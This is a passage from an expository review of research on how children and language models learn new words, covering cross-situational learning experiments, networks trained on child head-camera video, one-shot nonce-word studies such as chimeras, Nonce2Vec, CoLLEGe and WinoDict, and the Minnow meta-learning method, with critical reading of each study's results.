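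Fifteen people are too few to rule out a weak memory of the objects they didn't choose. Yurovsky and Frank (2014), in *An Integrative Account of Constraints on Cross-Situational Learning*, tested 1,196 adults online, with two to eight objects in view and up to eight trials between the two hearings of a word. The second scene contained the object the person had chosen before for half the words, and one they had seen but not chosen for the other half. All the other objects were new. People picked the old object more often than chance in both cases, at every level of difficulty. A second experiment, which also changed the word, showed that they weren't simply picking familiar objects.

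But they remembered their own guess much better than the alternatives, and the difference grew with the number of objects. Yurovsky and Frank fit the results with a model in which learners give most of their attention to their guess and spread the rest over everything else in view. Roembke and colleagues also favour a mixed account. The question is less settled for children. Some experiments suggest that young children keep only one guess, while other researchers think gradual, unconscious learning is more common in children than in adults.

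### A few-shot test for models

*MEWL* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) turned puzzles like these into a benchmark for models. Each problem has six computer-generated pictures of simple objects, captioned with made-up words. The model must then choose the right caption for a seventh picture from five options. Of the nine kinds of problem, the one closest to Yu and Smith's task shows three objects and three words per picture, with six words to learn. Others teach words for a shape, a spatial relation such as "left", or a number.

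The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where chance is 20%. The human scores come from 217 adults.

| | Shape | Three words, three objects | Spatial relation | Number | Average of all nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 92% | 79% | 49% | 94% | 74% |
| Flamingo-1.1B | 49% | 19% | 19% | 84% | 41% |
| BERT | 95% | 20% | 22% | 22% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 98% | 20% | 23% | 63% |

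Only Flamingo-1.1B, a small vision-language model, received the pictures. BERT and GPT-3.5 are text-only, so Jiang and colleagues gave them exact written descriptions of what each picture contained. GPT-3.5's 98% shows that a language model could compare several scenes within one prompt once someone had listed the objects for it, but not that it beat people at the same task. BERT received the same descriptions and scored at chance, even after training on thousands of these problems, so the descriptions alone didn't reveal the answer.

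These models are now several generations old, so their 2023 scores don't show what current models can do. Flamingo may have failed because it couldn't combine information across the pictures, or because it didn't represent the separate objects well enough to have anything to combine.

### How a network learns from paired images and speech

Researchers have trained networks on video from cameras worn on children's heads to find out whether cross-situational learning could work on what children really see and hear, without a written list of the objects present. Each training example pairs a video frame with whatever someone said at about that moment.

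The usual method is contrastive training. One part of the network turns a frame into a list of numbers, v, and another part turns an utterance into a list of the same length, u. In the simplest version, u is just the average of the embeddings of the words. The network takes a batch of pairs and compares every frame with every utterance. For frame i, training reduces

−log [exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ)],

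where the dot product v·u measures similarity and τ is a number that controls how much small differences matter. The quantity falls when the frame becomes more similar to its own utterance and less similar to the others in the batch. A second formula does the same for each utterance, so words compete for images and images compete for words, the combination that worked best in Gulordava's experiments.

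If someone says "ball" when a ball and a shoe are in view, training moves the network's representation of the word closer to its representation of the whole scene. Balls recur across many scenes with the word and shoes mostly don't, so "ball" ends up closest to balls. This is the tally method applied to images instead of a ready-made list of objects. The network doesn't make discrete guesses that it could keep or drop, so its success isn't evidence against Trueswell's account of how people learn words.

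### One child's video, then three

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of one child's video, recorded between the ages of six and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking hours and yielded 37,500 transcribed utterances. They first trained the visual part of a neural network on the video without words, then trained the network to match frames with utterances.

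In the test, the network received a word and chose among four images. With frames from the child's own video, it was right 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, where chance was 25%. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, the score fell to 26.7%, so the network had learned from utterances and frames that occurred together. It scored only 34.7% on photographs of new objects from 64 categories, shown against a white background.

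Some of the network's mistakes came from the child's surroundings. People mostly said "hand" while he was playing with sand, and the network linked "hand" to sand as well. A learner with strong mutual exclusivity might have resisted a second name for sand, but contrastive training makes two words similar when they occur with the same images. Evan Kidd, a psycholinguist who was not involved in the study, told Science News for *How do babies learn words?* (2024) that such results are "existence proofs", which show that children might learn this way but not whether they do.

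One child's home might also have been unusually easy to learn from. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, automatically transcribed about 500 hours of video from three children, including the original one. They trained separate networks for each child and tested them on 41 categories, using frames from that child's video. The best scores for the three children were 51%, 49% and 43%. After watching some of the recordings, they suspected that the third child's parents often talked about things unrelated to what the child could see.

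More video of the same kind helped only a little. Using all the available recordings from the original child, instead of the first portion, raised the score on the 22 categories from 56.9% to 63.2%.

### What 2,441 hours added

Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, trained networks on 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. They separated learning to see from learning words by giving each network a visual part that was already trained and stayed fixed, so the network had to learn only the words and how to connect them with the images. Some visual parts had been trained on about 1.7 billion uncaptioned images from the internet, and others only on frames from the children's video.

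The test used photographs of 60 common objects, from the same collection that Vong and colleagues used for their white-background test. The best network with internet-trained vision chose the right photograph out of four 81.6% of the time. Networks whose vision was trained on the children's video did better than chance when they had enough data, but they scored far below 81.6% at every amount of data.

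Internet-trained vision still did clearly better when Frank and colleagues tested the networks on frames from the children's cameras, so the resemblance between internet images and the test photographs does not fully explain its advantage. All the visual systems, including the weaker ones, could sort the objects in those photographs almost perfectly. They differed when the networks had to learn words from cluttered, badly framed scenes. To link a word to a cup, a learner needs a visual system that represents the cup in much the same way on a crowded table and in a dark corner, so that it can recognize that the same thing has recurred.

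Accuracy also depended on the speech in the training data. Frank and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify utterances that referred to something visible in their frame. It identified only 10% of them, though checks by human raters suggest that the true figure is about 16%. Training the best network on only the utterances Gemini identified raised its score to 88.8%. Removing them from the training data reduced accuracy dramatically, whereas removing an equal number of others improved it slightly.

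Another model had picked out the useful utterances for the network. A child would have to pick them out herself, using cues such as where the speaker is looking. Her own view sometimes makes this easy. According to *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, an infant can link a word to an object from a single exposure when the object is large and in the middle of her view.

Together, these results suggest that to learn words quickly, a learner has to recognise objects as the same kind of thing from one scene to the next, and that it helps greatly to know when people are talking about what she can see. Frank and colleagues connect this recognition with the classic proposals that children expect a word to name a whole object and to apply to other objects of similar shape. Their experiment doesn't show where such visual knowledge comes from. Children might learn it from looking, or evolution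 might supply part of it, and 1.7 billion internet images are not a realistic substitute for either. The test also covered words that had appeared in the networks' training, over 20 passes through the data, so it doesn't measure how quickly a network with good vision could learn one more word.

Frank and colleagues also compared the networks' progress with children's, using parents' reports of which words their children knew. A one-year-old has been awake for roughly 4,000 hours, longer than all the video combined, yet knows few of the test words. Children's knowledge grows very rapidly during the second year. The networks began to learn from much less data but improved more gradually. On a harder vocabulary test designed for children aged five to 12, the best network scored only 48%, partly because many of the words never occurred in its training data.

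The comparison is rough, since a parent's report is not a choice among four photographs, and the networks saw their data in random order. There is also reason to expect the curves to differ, because each network's visual part was fixed before it began learning words, even when that part was trained on the children's own video. A one-year-old is still learning to see, to remember and to follow other people's attention, and improvements in any of these could make later words easier to learn. A network with fixed vision can't show that effect. Testing for it would require a network whose vision improves while it learns words, with the video presented in the order the child experienced it.

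## A made-up word in ordinary sentences

Older children and adults learn many words without seeing what the words refer to. They read an unfamiliar word and get some idea of its meaning from the rest of the sentence. A text-only model gets the same evidence, so comparing it with people is more straightforward here than in tests with objects.

### What adults learn from one sentence

In *Getting the Gist is not Enough*, Borovsky, Elman and Kutas (2007) had 26 students read sentences that ended in either a real word or a made-up one. Some sentences left little doubt about the last word, such as "I just installed a new word processing program on my prese". Others could have ended in many ways, such as "His seat in the small classroom was next to the prese". Immediately afterwards, the students judged whether short sentences such as "He moved the prese" and "He sipped the prese" used the word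 properly. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

| Last word | Informative sentence | Uninformative sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 89% | 85% |
| Made-up | 82% | 72% |

After one informative sentence, the students judged uses of "prese" almost as well as uses of "computer". They learned something even from the less informative sentence, since a thing next to a classroom seat probably isn't a drink.

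The students also wore electrode caps. The brain produces a negative voltage, called the N400, about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is larger when the word is harder to fit with its context. Borovsky and colleagues measured it at the verb. Students who read "He sipped the" already knew that the sentence was about a prese, so a larger N400 at "sipped" than at "moved" was a sign that they took preses to be undrinkable. This difference was larger for made-up words from informative sentences than for those from uninformative ones.

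*Semantic integration of novel word meanings after a single exposure in context* (Borovsky, Elman and Kutas, 2010) describes a second experiment, in which 24 students read 12 short passages before each round of tests. One passage used "yerge" where a reader would expect "magazine". The students later saw "yerge" followed by a real word, such as "novel" or "accident". Words related to magazines produced a smaller N400, but only when "yerge" had appeared in an informative passage. The students did not respond faster to related words. The evidence that context mattered is also indirect. The effect was significant only after informative passages, but the three-way interaction that would have shown this difference directly was not significant.

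Neither experiment shows that people remembered the words for long. According to *The Role of Repeated Exposure to Multimodal Input in Incidental Acquisition*, students in the "prese" experiment took each test right after the new word and probably soon realised that they were supposed to learn it. Children seem to need more sentences. *Neurophysiological evidence of single-shot semantic mapping in the developing brain* reports that studies of 8- to 14-year-olds found similar changes in the N400 only after at least three.

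### Chimeras

The made-up word "prese" meant "computer", so the students only had to think of the familiar word that belonged in the sentence. In *Multimodal word meaning induction from minimal exposure to natural text*, Lazaridou, Marelli and Baroni (2017) instead used made-up words for things that have no ordinary name. Each word stood for a "chimera", a blend of two related things, such as a buffalo and an elephant. They took real sentences about either thing and replaced its name with the made-up word.

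*High-risk learning* (Herbelot and Baroni, 2017) gives the example of "valtuor", a blend of cucumber and celery. One sentence described a sandwich of valtuor and canned sardines, and the other listed valtuor with low-fat dairy products. After reading both, people rated how similar valtuor was to six other things. The average ratings were 3.00 for rhubarb, 2.86 for onion, 2.14 for strawberry, 1.71 for cushion, 1.43 for pear and 1.29 for limousine.

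People evidently understood that valtuor was some kind of vegetable, although they rated a cushion as more similar to it than a pear was. An average of 143 people rated each chimera, but all six ratings are multiples of one seventh, so each rating probably comes from only about seven people.

To compare a model with people, researchers rank the six things by the model's similarity scores and by the human ratings, then calculate Spearman's correlation:

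ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of things and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of thing i. Identical rankings give 1, and random rankings average 0. Suppose a model ranks the things as onion, rhubarb, pear, strawberry, cushion, limousine. That is arguably more sensible than the human ranking, but it scores only 0.77. With so much noise in the ratings, even an excellent model could not score close to 1.

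### Giving the word an embedding

The simplest way to give a model a new word is to average the embeddings of the other words in the sentence:

v_new = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n.

This works because words in the same sentence are often about the same topic, so "sardines" and "bread" put the embedding of "valtuor" somewhere near those of food words. The method ignores word order, though, so "The dog chased the dax" and "The dax chased the dog" give "dax" the same embedding.

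Lazaridou and colleagues used a sum instead of an average, but the two point in the same direction, so the usual measure of similarity gives the same result. Their embeddings combined information from text and images, and they concluded that the model behaved much as people did. When Herbelot and Baroni repeated the test with embeddings from text alone, the correlation with people was 0.34 after two sentences and 0.41 after six. The model's rankings were clearly related to people's but differed a good deal.

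Herbelot and Baroni tried to improve on this with Nonce2Vec, a modified version of Word2Vec. Word2Vec is an older system that learns a word's embedding by training it to predict the surrounding words. It normally takes small steps, with a learning rate of 0.025, so a single sentence hardly moves a new word from its random starting point. Nonce2Vec starts from the sum of the surrounding words and uses a learning rate of 1, which is 40 times higher. Other words are unaffected, because Nonce2Vec changes only the new word's embedding. After t training steps on the word, the rate is

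α = e^(−t/70),

so it falls to about 37% of its initial value after 70 steps. The idea is to move the word quickly to roughly the right place and then adjust it more carefully.

In one test, Herbelot and Baroni pretended that a known word such as "insulin" was new and gave each system the first sentence of the word's Wikipedia article. They then recorded where the word's original embedding, which Word2Vec had learned from all of Wikipedia, ranked among the new embedding's nearest neighbours. This test had no human participants. The table shows the median rank out of 259,376 words, where lower is better, and the correlations with people's ratings of chimeras.

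| Method | Rank after a definition | Chimeras, two sentences | Chimeras, four sentences | Chimeras, six sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word2Vec | 111,012 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sum of surrounding words | 861 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Nonce2Vec | 623 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Nonce2Vec did better than the sum on definitions but not on chimeras. Herbelot and Baroni suggest this is because the chimera sentences were chosen at random, and the most useful one didn't always come first. Nonce2Vec makes its largest updates at the beginning, however uninformative the first sentence is. Borovsky's students also learned much more from some sentences than from others. A learner who can tell which sentences are more informative could wait for one of those before committing to a meaning.

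Lampinen and McClelland (2017), in *One-shot and few-shot learning of word embeddings*, used a network that took account of word order. They trained it to predict the next word on more than 40,000 sentences, leaving out the 20 that contained a particular word, such as "bonuses". They then froze the rest of the network and trained only the embeddings for "bonuses" on one to ten of the omitted sentences, going through them 100 times. They tested the network on the other ten sentences.

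Lampinen and McClelland measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average surprisal per word. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely words. In an experiment with 100 words and ten training sentences for each, they started each word's embedding at the average of the surrounding words' embeddings and then fitted it. This lowered perplexity by about 11 percentage points more than averaging alone, and did about as well as including the sentences in the network's original training. They did not compare the network with people.

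The network had learned only part of what people learn. It had two embeddings for each word, one for reading the word and one for predicting it, and nearly all the improvement came from the second. After one sentence, changing the first alone had almost no effect. The network became better at predicting where "bonuses" belonged, but hardly any better at using the word to predict the rest of the sentence. The students who read "prese" needed something closer to this last ability, because they had to judge what a person could do with one.

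Freezing the other weights also didn't fully protect the network's earlier abilities. The probabilities of all words must sum to one, so a network that gives "bonuses" too much probability gives other words too little. With ten training sentences, perplexity on ordinary text rose by up to 1%. Adding 100 training sentences without the new word reduced the increase to at most 0.06%.

### Training a network to produce embeddings

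Fitting an embedding starts from scratch each time, so the system never gets better at learning words. Teehan, Lake and Ren (2024), in *CoLLEGe*, used meta-learning instead. They trained a separate network to read a few sentences containing a new word and produce embeddings for LLaMA-2 7B, a language model from Meta. During training, they treated an existing word as new, produced its embeddings from some sentences, and adjusted the separate network so that LLaMA could better predict another passage containing the word. LLaMA itself did not change. (Minnow, a later method, trains the language model itself to use new words from context.)

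The system answered 44 fill-in-the-blank questions from a preparation book for the GRE, an American exam for graduate school. Each answer option was a new token, and the only information about it was one to four example sentences written by GPT-4. In another test, the system had to match a definition of a slang term with one of four sets of tweets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

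| Method | GRE, one sentence | GRE, four sentences | Slang, one tweet | Slang, four tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 8% | 8% | 25% | 25% |
| Fitting the embedding, two steps | 7% | 7% | 32% | 33% |
| Examples in the prompt | 14% | 22% | 41% | 54% |
| CoLLEGe | 35% | 45% | 49% | 60% |

LLaMA scored 75% on the GRE questions when given the real words, so CoLLEGe recovered a substantial part of that performance. But the comparison with prompting is not entirely fair, because the new words in the prompts were tokens with random embeddings, which LLaMA had not been trained to handle. A made-up word spelled with familiar tokens might have worked better. Teehan and colleagues also ran their version of Lampinen and McClelland's method for far fewer steps than the original, because they found that more steps made the results worse.

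Teehan and colleagues also asked LLaMA to define the new words, using only the embeddings. After the system read a sentence about a therapist applying acupressure to points on a patient's body, LLaMA defined the word as a substance for healing or soothing part of the body. That definition is wrong, but a person who read only that sentence might well make the same mistake. Nobody gave people these tests, so there is no human score to compare with CoLLEGe's.

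In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) returned to fitting only the new embedding, but to create words that would control a model's behaviour. They trained each word on responses with a certain property, such as flattery or short length, so that using the word in a request would produce that kind of response. They could then ask the model what the word meant and check the explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. The new words clearly affected what the model wrote next, whereas those in Lampinen and McClelland's small network barely did. But the training used many examples, so this is not evidence of one-shot learning.

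### Defining the word in the prompt

People usually just tell a chatbot what a new word means. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues (2020) gave the model definitions of made-up words and asked it to use them in sentences. For "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about playing one at home. The paper showed a handful of plausible sentences like this but gave no score.

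*WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) scores this ability using puzzles from two collections, Winograd and WinoGrande, in which one word determines the answer. In one puzzle, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", so "they" means the councilmen. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators. *WinoDict* replaces the crucial word in 496 such puzzles with a made-up one and supplies a dictionary definition. For example, "they feared violence" becomes "they plested violence", where "to plest" means to be scared of something or to want to avoid it.

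The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Chance is 50%, and the models saw five solved examples first.

| | Winograd, real word | Winograd, new word | WinoGrande, real word | WinoGrande, new word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 91.7% | 94.0% | 83.3% |
| PaLM 540B | 95.6% | 78.6% | 85.8% | 68.5% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 91.1% | 72.9% | 72.5% | 61.3% |

New words made the puzzles harder for people too, but less so than for PaLM, then Google's largest language model. The human scores for new words come from only ten volunteers, who answered 15 questions each, while the human scores for real words come from an earlier study with other participants.

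Part of PaLM's difficulty came from having extra text to process. When the prompt included a definition of the original, familiar word, PaLM's scores fell from 95.6% to 93.8% on Winograd and from 85.8% to 84.4% on WinoGrande. Replacing the familiar word with a new one lowered the scores by about a further 15 or 16 points. With new words, PaLM scored 72.2% on Winograd when the definition came before the puzzle, where a person would expect it, and 78.6% when it came afterwards.

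PaLM and GPT-3 improved with size and with more solved examples, and both are now several generations old. The size of the gap in 2022 is therefore weak evidence about current models.

### Working out a property from "because" or "although"

A definition states a word's meaning, but most sentences only imply something about it. If Lucy says "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", a listener can infer that wugs are leafy vegetables. The listener can infer the same from "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", because Lucy presents her dislike as a reason not to prefer wugs.

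For *WUGNECTIVES*, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) wrote 740 sentences of this sort and put each into 12 different prompts. Some sentences were about preferences, and some were about which of two invented festivals started first. Others, such as "I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice", implied that daxes are a kind of wug. They tested 17 models with between 500 million and 14 billion weights. Random guessing would score 50% on every test.

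Most models did better than chance with "because" and similar words. All performed at chance with "although" and similar words, and often below chance when the sentence began with "although" or "even though". The best model overall, a version of Qwen2.5 trained on step-by-step reasoning, scored 82% on examples and over 75% on causes, but did no better than the others with "although". How often a connecting word appeared in a large collection of internet text did not predict how well the models handled it.

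The scores below chance suggest that some errors come from ignoring the connecting word and assuming that people prefer things with properties they love and without properties they hate. A model that always did this would get every "because" sentence right and every "although" sentence wrong. A model that sometimes did this and sometimes understood "although" could score near 50%, but so could one that always answered yes.

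Brubaker and colleagues also replaced the made-up words with real ones, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale". Scores rose, and larger models then did better than smaller ones, but "although" remained the hardest. Familiar facts can easily hide a weakness, because a model that knows mangos are fruits can answer correctly without understanding the sentence.

The researchers chose the correct answers themselves and did not test people. They acknowledge that the "although" sentences could be read differently in some contexts. Earlier studies of brain responses found that people have more difficulty with such sentences than with causal ones, so they might make some of the same mistakes as the models. The results may not apply to the much larger models in use at the end of 2026.

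### Clues in the spelling and familiar concepts

Even a made-up word suggests something before it is defined. The festivals in WUGNECTIVES have names like "Wugfest", and the places have names like "Fepopolis", so the spelling shows what kind of thing each name refers to. "Gigamuru" sounds vaguely Japanese. For a model, the tokens in such words may also carry associations from training, and Brubaker and colleagues recognise that this makes it hard to call the words truly new. They swapped the made-up words between sentences so that a preference for one of them would not raise the score.

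In WinoDict, PaLM's accuracy did not clearly depend on how closely a made-up word resembled the original word or English words in general. PaLM did worse when Eisenschlos and colleagues gave new definitions to familiar words instead of made-up ones. On Winograd, it scored 75.6% with familiar words and 78.6% with made-up words. On WinoGrande, it scored 60.4% and 68.5%, respectively. The old meanings apparently interfered with the new ones.

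New tokens like those in CoLLEGe avoid the problem because they have no spelling. But people who read a new word can get clues from its resemblance to other words and from its ending, which can also reveal its grammatical category. Removing the spelling therefore makes the test cleaner for models but less like reading a new word.

The other difficulty is that a new word may mean the same as one the model has already learned. "Plest" is a new name for "fear", so a model can solve the puzzle by finding the old word that fits the definition and substituting it. When Eisenschlos and colleagues gave PaLM a synonym instead of a definition, its score rose to 88.4% on Winograd and 78.2% on WinoGrande. PaLM therefore seems to have had more trouble interpreting the definition than using the new word once it had a familiar equivalent.

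They wrote 20 more puzzles, using meanings that have no single English word, to find out whether the models relied on such substitutions. One came from the Spanish "estrenar", which they define as wearing a piece of clothing for the first time. PaLM scored 76%, about the same as on the main test, and they concluded that substitution was probably not the explanation. But with only 20 puzzles, the true figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 95%. The "estrenar" puzzle also doesn't require knowing that the word means wearing something for the first time. Someone who can't wait to estrenar her new dress must love it, and the answer is the same if the word is replaced with "wear". A model trained partly on Spanish text may also already know the concept.

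The chimeras only partly avoid this difficulty. No ordinary word means a blend of cucumber and celery, but each sentence was originally about one or the other, and a model that interprets the made-up word as "some salad vegetable" will rank most of the comparisons sensibly.

How much this matters depends on whether the models are compared with adults or young children. Adults often learn new words for things they can already name. For example, Borovsky and colleagues note that someone who knows "happy" can learn "jocund" as a variation on it. Young children more often learn names for things they have no word for, and sometimes have to form the concept as well. A model that learns "plest" from a definition is therefore much closer to an adult learning "jocund" than to a toddler learning the name of a gadget she has never seen.

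## Minnow: training a model to learn words from context

PaLM, GPT-3 and similar models learned to use new words from context as a by-product of predicting enormous amounts of text. Children learn to do this from far less language. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, by Wentao Wang, Guangyuan Jiang, Tal Linzen and Brenden Lake, tests whether a small model can do it too when it is trained on roughly as much language as a child hears and its training includes practice at learning words. Their method, Minnow, uses meta-learning, as CoLLEGe does, but it trains the language model itself and never gives a new word its own embedding.

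### How the practice works

For training, Wang and colleagues picked nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that occurred at least five times in a collection of text but were not among its most common words. For each word they gathered sentences that used it, never assigning one sentence to two words. They then split each word's sentences into groups of five and replaced the word with a placeholder.

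Their own example uses three sentences about skiing. With BLANK for the placeholder, the model reads:

- Susie learned to BLANK last winter
- People BLANK on tall mountains where there's lots of snow
- I saw Susie BLANK fast down the snowy mountain

The sentences form one sequence, with a special marker between them, and the model predicts each token from everything before it. If x₁ to x₅ are the five sentences in a group, training reduces

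−Σₖ log P(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁).

By the third sentence, a model that has inferred that BLANK is something people do on snowy mountains can assign a higher probability to words like "down" and "mountain" than a model that ignores the earlier sentences. Training therefore strengthens whatever in the network uses those earlier sentences.

Every practice word has the same placeholder, and this is what stops the model from memorising the words. If "ski" kept its own token, the model could store the connection with snow in that token's embedding, and after a while it would no longer need the other sentences. But the next group might use the placeholder for "kettle". When the model trains on a batch of groups, the placeholder's embedding e changes by roughly

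Δe = −η Σᵢ gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient from group i and η is the step size. What "ski" and "kettle" each require differs, so over thousands of words those parts mostly cancel. What remains is common to all the words, perhaps little more than that an unfamiliar word stands here. Hill's agent had to learn from context for the same reason.

To keep the model from learning "ski" from other sentences, Wang and colleagues removed the practice words from its vocabulary and replaced them with an "unknown word" token wherever else they occurred. But they counted "ski", "skis" and "skiing" as three separate words, so a model tested on one form may have learned another through ordinary training.

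Batches of these exercises alternated with batches of unrelated sentences, from which the model learned the rest of the language. The researchers trained separate models on speech to North American children from CHILDES and on BabyLM, which also includes children's books, conversations between adults, and Wikipedia articles. BabyLM comes from a competition for models trained on limited text, which still has a track for under 10 million words (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

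| | CHILDES | BabyLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training text, in tokens | 5.8 million | 7.8 million |
| Practice words | 7,790 | 15,821 |
| Average sentences per practice word | 26 | 7 |
| Size of the ordinary vocabulary | 2,179 | 22,696 |
| Weights in the model | 87 million | 103 million |

### Matching a sentence to a word

The main test used words that the models had never practised. For each of four such words, the model read four sentences containing the placeholder. It then had to choose which of the four words belonged in a new sentence. Its answer was the word whose four sentences led it to assign the new sentence the highest probability.

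Wang and colleagues gave the same test to Llama-3 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights, using "dax" as the new word. They also tested it with the new word deleted from every sentence, and again after fine-tuning it with Minnow. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including results for a version of the test with eight words to choose from.

| Text and number of choices | Chance | Small model trained with Minnow | Llama-3 with "dax" | Llama-3 with the word deleted | Llama-3 fine-tuned with Minnow |
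| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CHILDES, four | 25% | 72% | 71% | 58% | 79% |
| CHILDES, eight | 12.5% | 60% | 60% | 46% | 70% |
| BabyLM, four | 25% | 77% | 78% | 70% | 87% |
| BabyLM, eight | 12.5% | 68% | 70% | 60% | 81% |

The small models did about as well as Llama-3, which Meta trained on some two million times as much text. (The one-point differences mean nothing with about a thousand test words in CHILDES and two thousand in BabyLM.)

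Llama's scores with the new word deleted make this much less impressive. It still chose correctly among four options 58% and 70% of the time, even though it had no word to learn. Sentences about amulets tend to mention sorcerers and luck, so a model can match them by topic without learning the word "amulet". On BabyLM, adding "dax" raised Llama's score by only eight points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but they don't report how the small models did with the word deleted, so it is unclear how much of the 72% and 77% reflects word learning.

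The small models also had an advantage because they were trained on the same kind of text as the test, in exactly the same format. Llama had to process "dax" in place of words of every kind, as in "Susie goes dax in the winter", where a reader expects a word ending in "-ing". But Llama's training data probably included most of the hidden words, and perhaps some of the actual sentences.

In another test, devised by Najoung Kim and Paul Smolensky, the model can't succeed by matching topics. It reads one sentence for each of two new words, and these sentences show, for example, that one word is a noun and the other a verb. It then chooses which word fits an unrelated sentence such as "The colonel BLANK us to a hotel". Guessing would be right half the time. Llama scored 64% with "dax" and 83% after fine-tuning, while the small models averaged 77% when trained on BabyLM and 67% when trained on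 CHILDES.

Those averages combine very different scores for different pairs of categories. The CHILDES models distinguished verbs from adjectives 92% of the time, but scored only 54% on adjectives and adverbs, and 39% on verbs and adverbs, which is below chance. They also treated many words in the test sentences as "unknown", which may have made the sentences easier by leaving mostly grammatical words. Still, the better scores are good evidence that a small model can learn something about a particular word from one sentence, even if only the word's grammatical category.

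### What fine-tuning changed in Llama

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only Llama's embeddings of the placeholder and of the marker between sentences, about 16,000 of its eight billion parameters. Such a small change is unlikely to have given Llama a new way of learning words. More probably, Llama could already do most of what the tests required, and fine-tuning gave it a clearer signal than "dax" that a word was unfamiliar. If so, the 78% understates what Llama could do before fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that the made-up word may have held it back.

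Llama's definitions support this reading. The new word in this task was "wug", the name of a birdlike creature in a famous language test. After a sentence about a woman who preferred "the wug wilderness" to city life, Llama defined a wug as "a small, furry animal". The fine-tuned version, given the placeholder instead of "wug", produced "not having a definite shape or form". This is also wrong, since the real word was "untrammeled", but it does define an adjective.

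It is also doubtful that the words were new to Llama. In *KoAGE* (2026), a study of recent Korean words, giving models a definition raised their accuracy by 10.8 percentage points for words more recent than their training data, but by only 3.3 points for older words, many of which they presumably knew already. An example sentence raised accuracy by 13 points for institutional terms, which are often strings of familiar nouns, and by 20 or 21 points for words whose form revealed less about their meaning. The form of Minnow's placeholder reveals nothing about the word's meaning, so Llama has to rely on the sentences. But it could use them to recall the missing English word, in which case it would not have to learn anything.

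### Writing sentences and definitions

Wang and colleagues also had Llama write a new sentence for each word after reading four examples, and define words after reading one example. The example sentences came from either BabyLM or Lazaridou's set of chimeras. GPT-4o compared the answers from before and after fine-tuning and chose the better one or marked them as tied. The researchers ran these tests on two versions of Llama, the base model and one that Meta had trained further to follow instructions.

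| Version and task | Won by original Llama | Won by Llama with Minnow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, BabyLM sentences | 32% | 52% |
| Basic, chimera sentences | 42% | 55% |
| Basic, definitions | 29% | 39% |
| Instruction-trained, BabyLM sentences | 41% | 47% |
| Instruction-trained, chimera sentences | 52% | 36% |
| Instruction-trained, definitions | 33% | 37% |

Minnow did better in every comparison in the table except on chimeras with the instruction-trained version. There were only 33 chimeras. Minnow lost 12 to 17 on them with the instruction-trained version and won 18 to 14 with the basic version, and neither result would be surprising if the two sets of answers were equally good. The answers in the table were generated by always taking Llama's most probable next token. When tokens were instead picked at random from the likely ones, the instruction-trained version with Minnow also lost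 on definitions, by 28% to 33%.

The sentences the models wrote give a better idea of what the fine-tuned model had learned. After examples about sorcery and good luck, it wrote about a woman who felt guilty "for keeping his" amulet, using the word for something a person can own. The original Llama wrote about the "narrative treatment" of amulets in the media, a sentence that would suit almost any noun. But for "restores", the fine-tuned model only repeated the placeholder, and for some other words it reworded an example.

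Even a person could find it difficult to choose the better description. For a blend of alligator and rattlesnake, the fine-tuned model described an animal with "a thick, black coat" and the original model described a "large, black, furry creature". The researcher who compared them by hand preferred the fine-tuned model's description because alligators aren't furry, but alligators don't have thick coats either.

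The models' definitions could also be compared with dictionary-style answers, and fine-tuning brought the wording closer to these for both versions of Llama. In one example sentence, a collector inspects an antique watch and disappoints its seller by calling it a "swiz". The instruction-trained version with Minnow defined the word as "a thing that is not genuine or authentic". A swiz is a deception or trick, so this definition includes the fakery but omits the intention to deceive.

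### Is a child's share of language enough?

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model can develop few-shot word learning from human-scale input. The amount of text is realistic, since by Frank's estimate a child would take between six months and five years to hear 5.8 million words. But the models went through the text up to 30 times. Each pass through CHILDES contained between 34,000 and 40,000 groups of sentences, and each group was an exercise in learning a word, so a full run gave a model more than a million exercises.

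Minnow's biggest omission is a comparison with a small model trained on the same text without the exercises. Llama shows that ordinary training can produce this ability when there is enough text, but not whether it could do so with only as much language as a child encounters. Cacioli's small models had no such exercises, but their main test gave no examples of the new nouns, so it can't replace this comparison. Frank cites Minnow when suggesting that rapid word learning in language models may come from meta-learning instead of ordinary training, but without the comparison, Minnow can't show how much the exercises contributed.

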